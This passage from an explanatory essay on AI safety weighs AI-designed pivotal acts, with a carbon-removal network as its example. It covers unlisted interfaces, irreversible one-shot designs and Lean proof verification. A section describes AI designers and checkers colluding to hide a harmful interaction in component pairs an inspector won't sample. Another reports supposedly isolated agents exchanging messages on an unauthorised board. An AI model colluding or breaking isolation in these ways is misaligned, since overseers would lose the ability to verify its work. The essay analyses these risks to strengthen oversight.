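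The energy supply concerns the whole network, but a person with a calculator can check it in a minute without building the network. If each tonne takes 2,000 kilowatt-hours, 10 billion tonnes take 20,000 terawatt-hours a year. The design fails because that is roughly two-thirds of the electricity the world now generates.

The oceans' response is much harder to check. Seawater and vegetation on land have taken up about half of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and they would release some of it again as the concentration in the air fell. A chemist can study seawater in a tank, but the tank has no currents, no deep water and very little life. Running a single removal plant would not test the response either. Lowering the concentration by one part per million means removing about 7.8 billion tonnes, so a plant that removes a million tonnes a year lowers it by about 0.00013 parts per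 million, which is too little for any instrument to distinguish from natural variation. At full scale, the network would lower the concentration by up to 1.3 parts per million a year, and scientists could compare the oceans' response with their models.

### Interfaces that nobody listed

The table contains only the requirements somebody thought of. On a shared computer, a separation kernel can block every path the designers didn't list, but it can't isolate the machine from the surrounding air. Biologists who used Cello had a similar problem because genes that aren't connected in a design still share a cell.

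For example, in the late 1920s chemists chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace the toxic gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything, so they passed every reasonable test of a refrigerant. But they are also stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. No one had considered that refrigerators could affect the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, more than forty years after CFCs were chosen.

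Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone by reasoning about chemistry, before anyone had noticed a hole in the ozone layer. People could understand the problem, but somebody had to ask what happens to CFCs after they leak. An AI system might generate such questions much faster than people do. People could then judge its answers one by one, as Christiano suggests, but they could not be sure that it had included every question that mattered.

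A cautious world model can reduce the need for a complete list. Designers of the carbon network could require that machines release only clean air and captured gas, and could measure what comes out. They would then not have to trace every way a leaked chemical could do harm. This works for a sealed machine, but not for an effect the design is meant to have, such as changing the composition of the atmosphere.

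Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental rather than practical. One argument, which Young describes as ongoing work, is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. But such a result concerns the hardest cases, and designers may be able to choose a design that avoids them.

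### A design that people use once

If a team wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 successful trials in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A team planning a single irreversible act can't run any full-scale trials beforehand, so its confidence has to come from tests of the components, smaller versions and models.

The Webb telescope worked under a similar restriction, but its engineers knew a great deal about the conditions in space. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related case for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A modern engineer can be confident in a new bridge before anyone drives over it, but engineers learned part of what they know from bridges that collapsed. They would have no such failures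 to learn from for the first design of a new kind, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that a bad enough failure would leave nobody to record it.

Smaller versions, like the single carbon plant, also miss effects that appear only at full size. Engineers could build the network gradually and watch for surprises. If they began with one plant that removes a million tonnes a year and doubled capacity every year, they would need more than 13 years to reach 10 billion tonnes a year. They could stop at any point, and most of the harm from an unexpected effect would probably build up slowly. The harm from CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, built up slowly enough for governments to respond. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

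Yudkowsky would answer that a pivotal act can't take 13 years, because it has to be finished before other developers catch up with the leading one, which he expects to happen within months or a few years. An act can also be rehearsed only if nobody wants to prevent it. He points out that nobody could practise destroying the world's GPUs, because other people would notice the first attempt and respond.

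Some of the preparation might still be reversible. A team could test its machines in a sealed building, give them a limited supply of fuel, or design them to stop unless an operator renews their permission every hour. People could test the stopping component thoroughly. But stopping is a safeguard only if the stopped system is safe, as Ariane 5's shutdown rule showed. An act that depends on surprise or speed might be more dangerous if it is stopped halfway than if it is completed.

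### Designers that share mistakes or cooperate

The plan also relies on different AI systems to design and check different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two safeguards are far more reliable than one if they fail independently, but the language models described earlier often made the same mistakes. If several AI systems learned from the same textbooks that a dangerous reaction is harmless, the designer, the checker and the critic might all miss the danger.

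The problem would be worse if the AI systems cooperated to hide flaws. Suppose a design has 1,000 components, and the systems hide a single harmful interaction between two of them. Each component passes its own tests, and an inspector who checks a small random sample of pairs will almost certainly miss the interaction. If the systems know which pairs the inspector will check, they can hide the interaction in a pair that won't be checked.

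Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate even if they had different goals. An AI designer could hide something in its design that benefits the AI checker, and the checker would approve the design in return. He adds that the systems would need to be able to verify each other's commitments, and that human-level systems couldn't do this. If the systems in the proposal really are limited, they might therefore be too weak to cooperate in this way.

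Drexler argues that people can make such cooperation difficult by using AI systems with different training and information, giving them no shared memory, and rewarding critics for exposing flaws. A conspiracy among many systems then fails if even one of them reports it. This is a good reason to expect less cooperation, but only if the systems are actually separated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. People would therefore also have to check that the systems are isolated, much as they would check that two programs on a computer cannot write into each other's memory.

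### What people can already verify

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that people can check work they couldn't have produced. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Many of them came with proofs in Lean, the language used in the *Vero* benchmark. A small program checks each step of a Lean proof, so a mathematician has to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and no person could have found it. A false step fails the check even if the AI systems that wrote different parts of the proof had cooperated or shared a mistake. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

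Size and cleverness alone therefore don't make an AI's output uncheckable. But a theorem about numbers doesn't depend on the physical world. Once the checker accepts the proof and people agree on what the statement means, nothing that happens in the ocean can make it false. A proof about the carbon network would be just as certain mathematically, but it would apply to the actual network only as far as its world model described that network accurately.

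Verified software lies between the two. Its specification covers messages and memory, which people can describe exactly, but the software also has effects in the world. If AI agents could prove the software of hospitals, power stations and banks secure, attackers with powerful AI would have far fewer ways in. Each improvement would be useful by itself, and engineers could test it in one place and withdraw it if it caused trouble. Ammann says the programme now aims for this kind of gain in resilience instead of agreement on a gatekeeper. This approach avoids the problem of the single attempt, but Yudkowsky would not count it as a pivotal act, because secure power stations do not stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI system.
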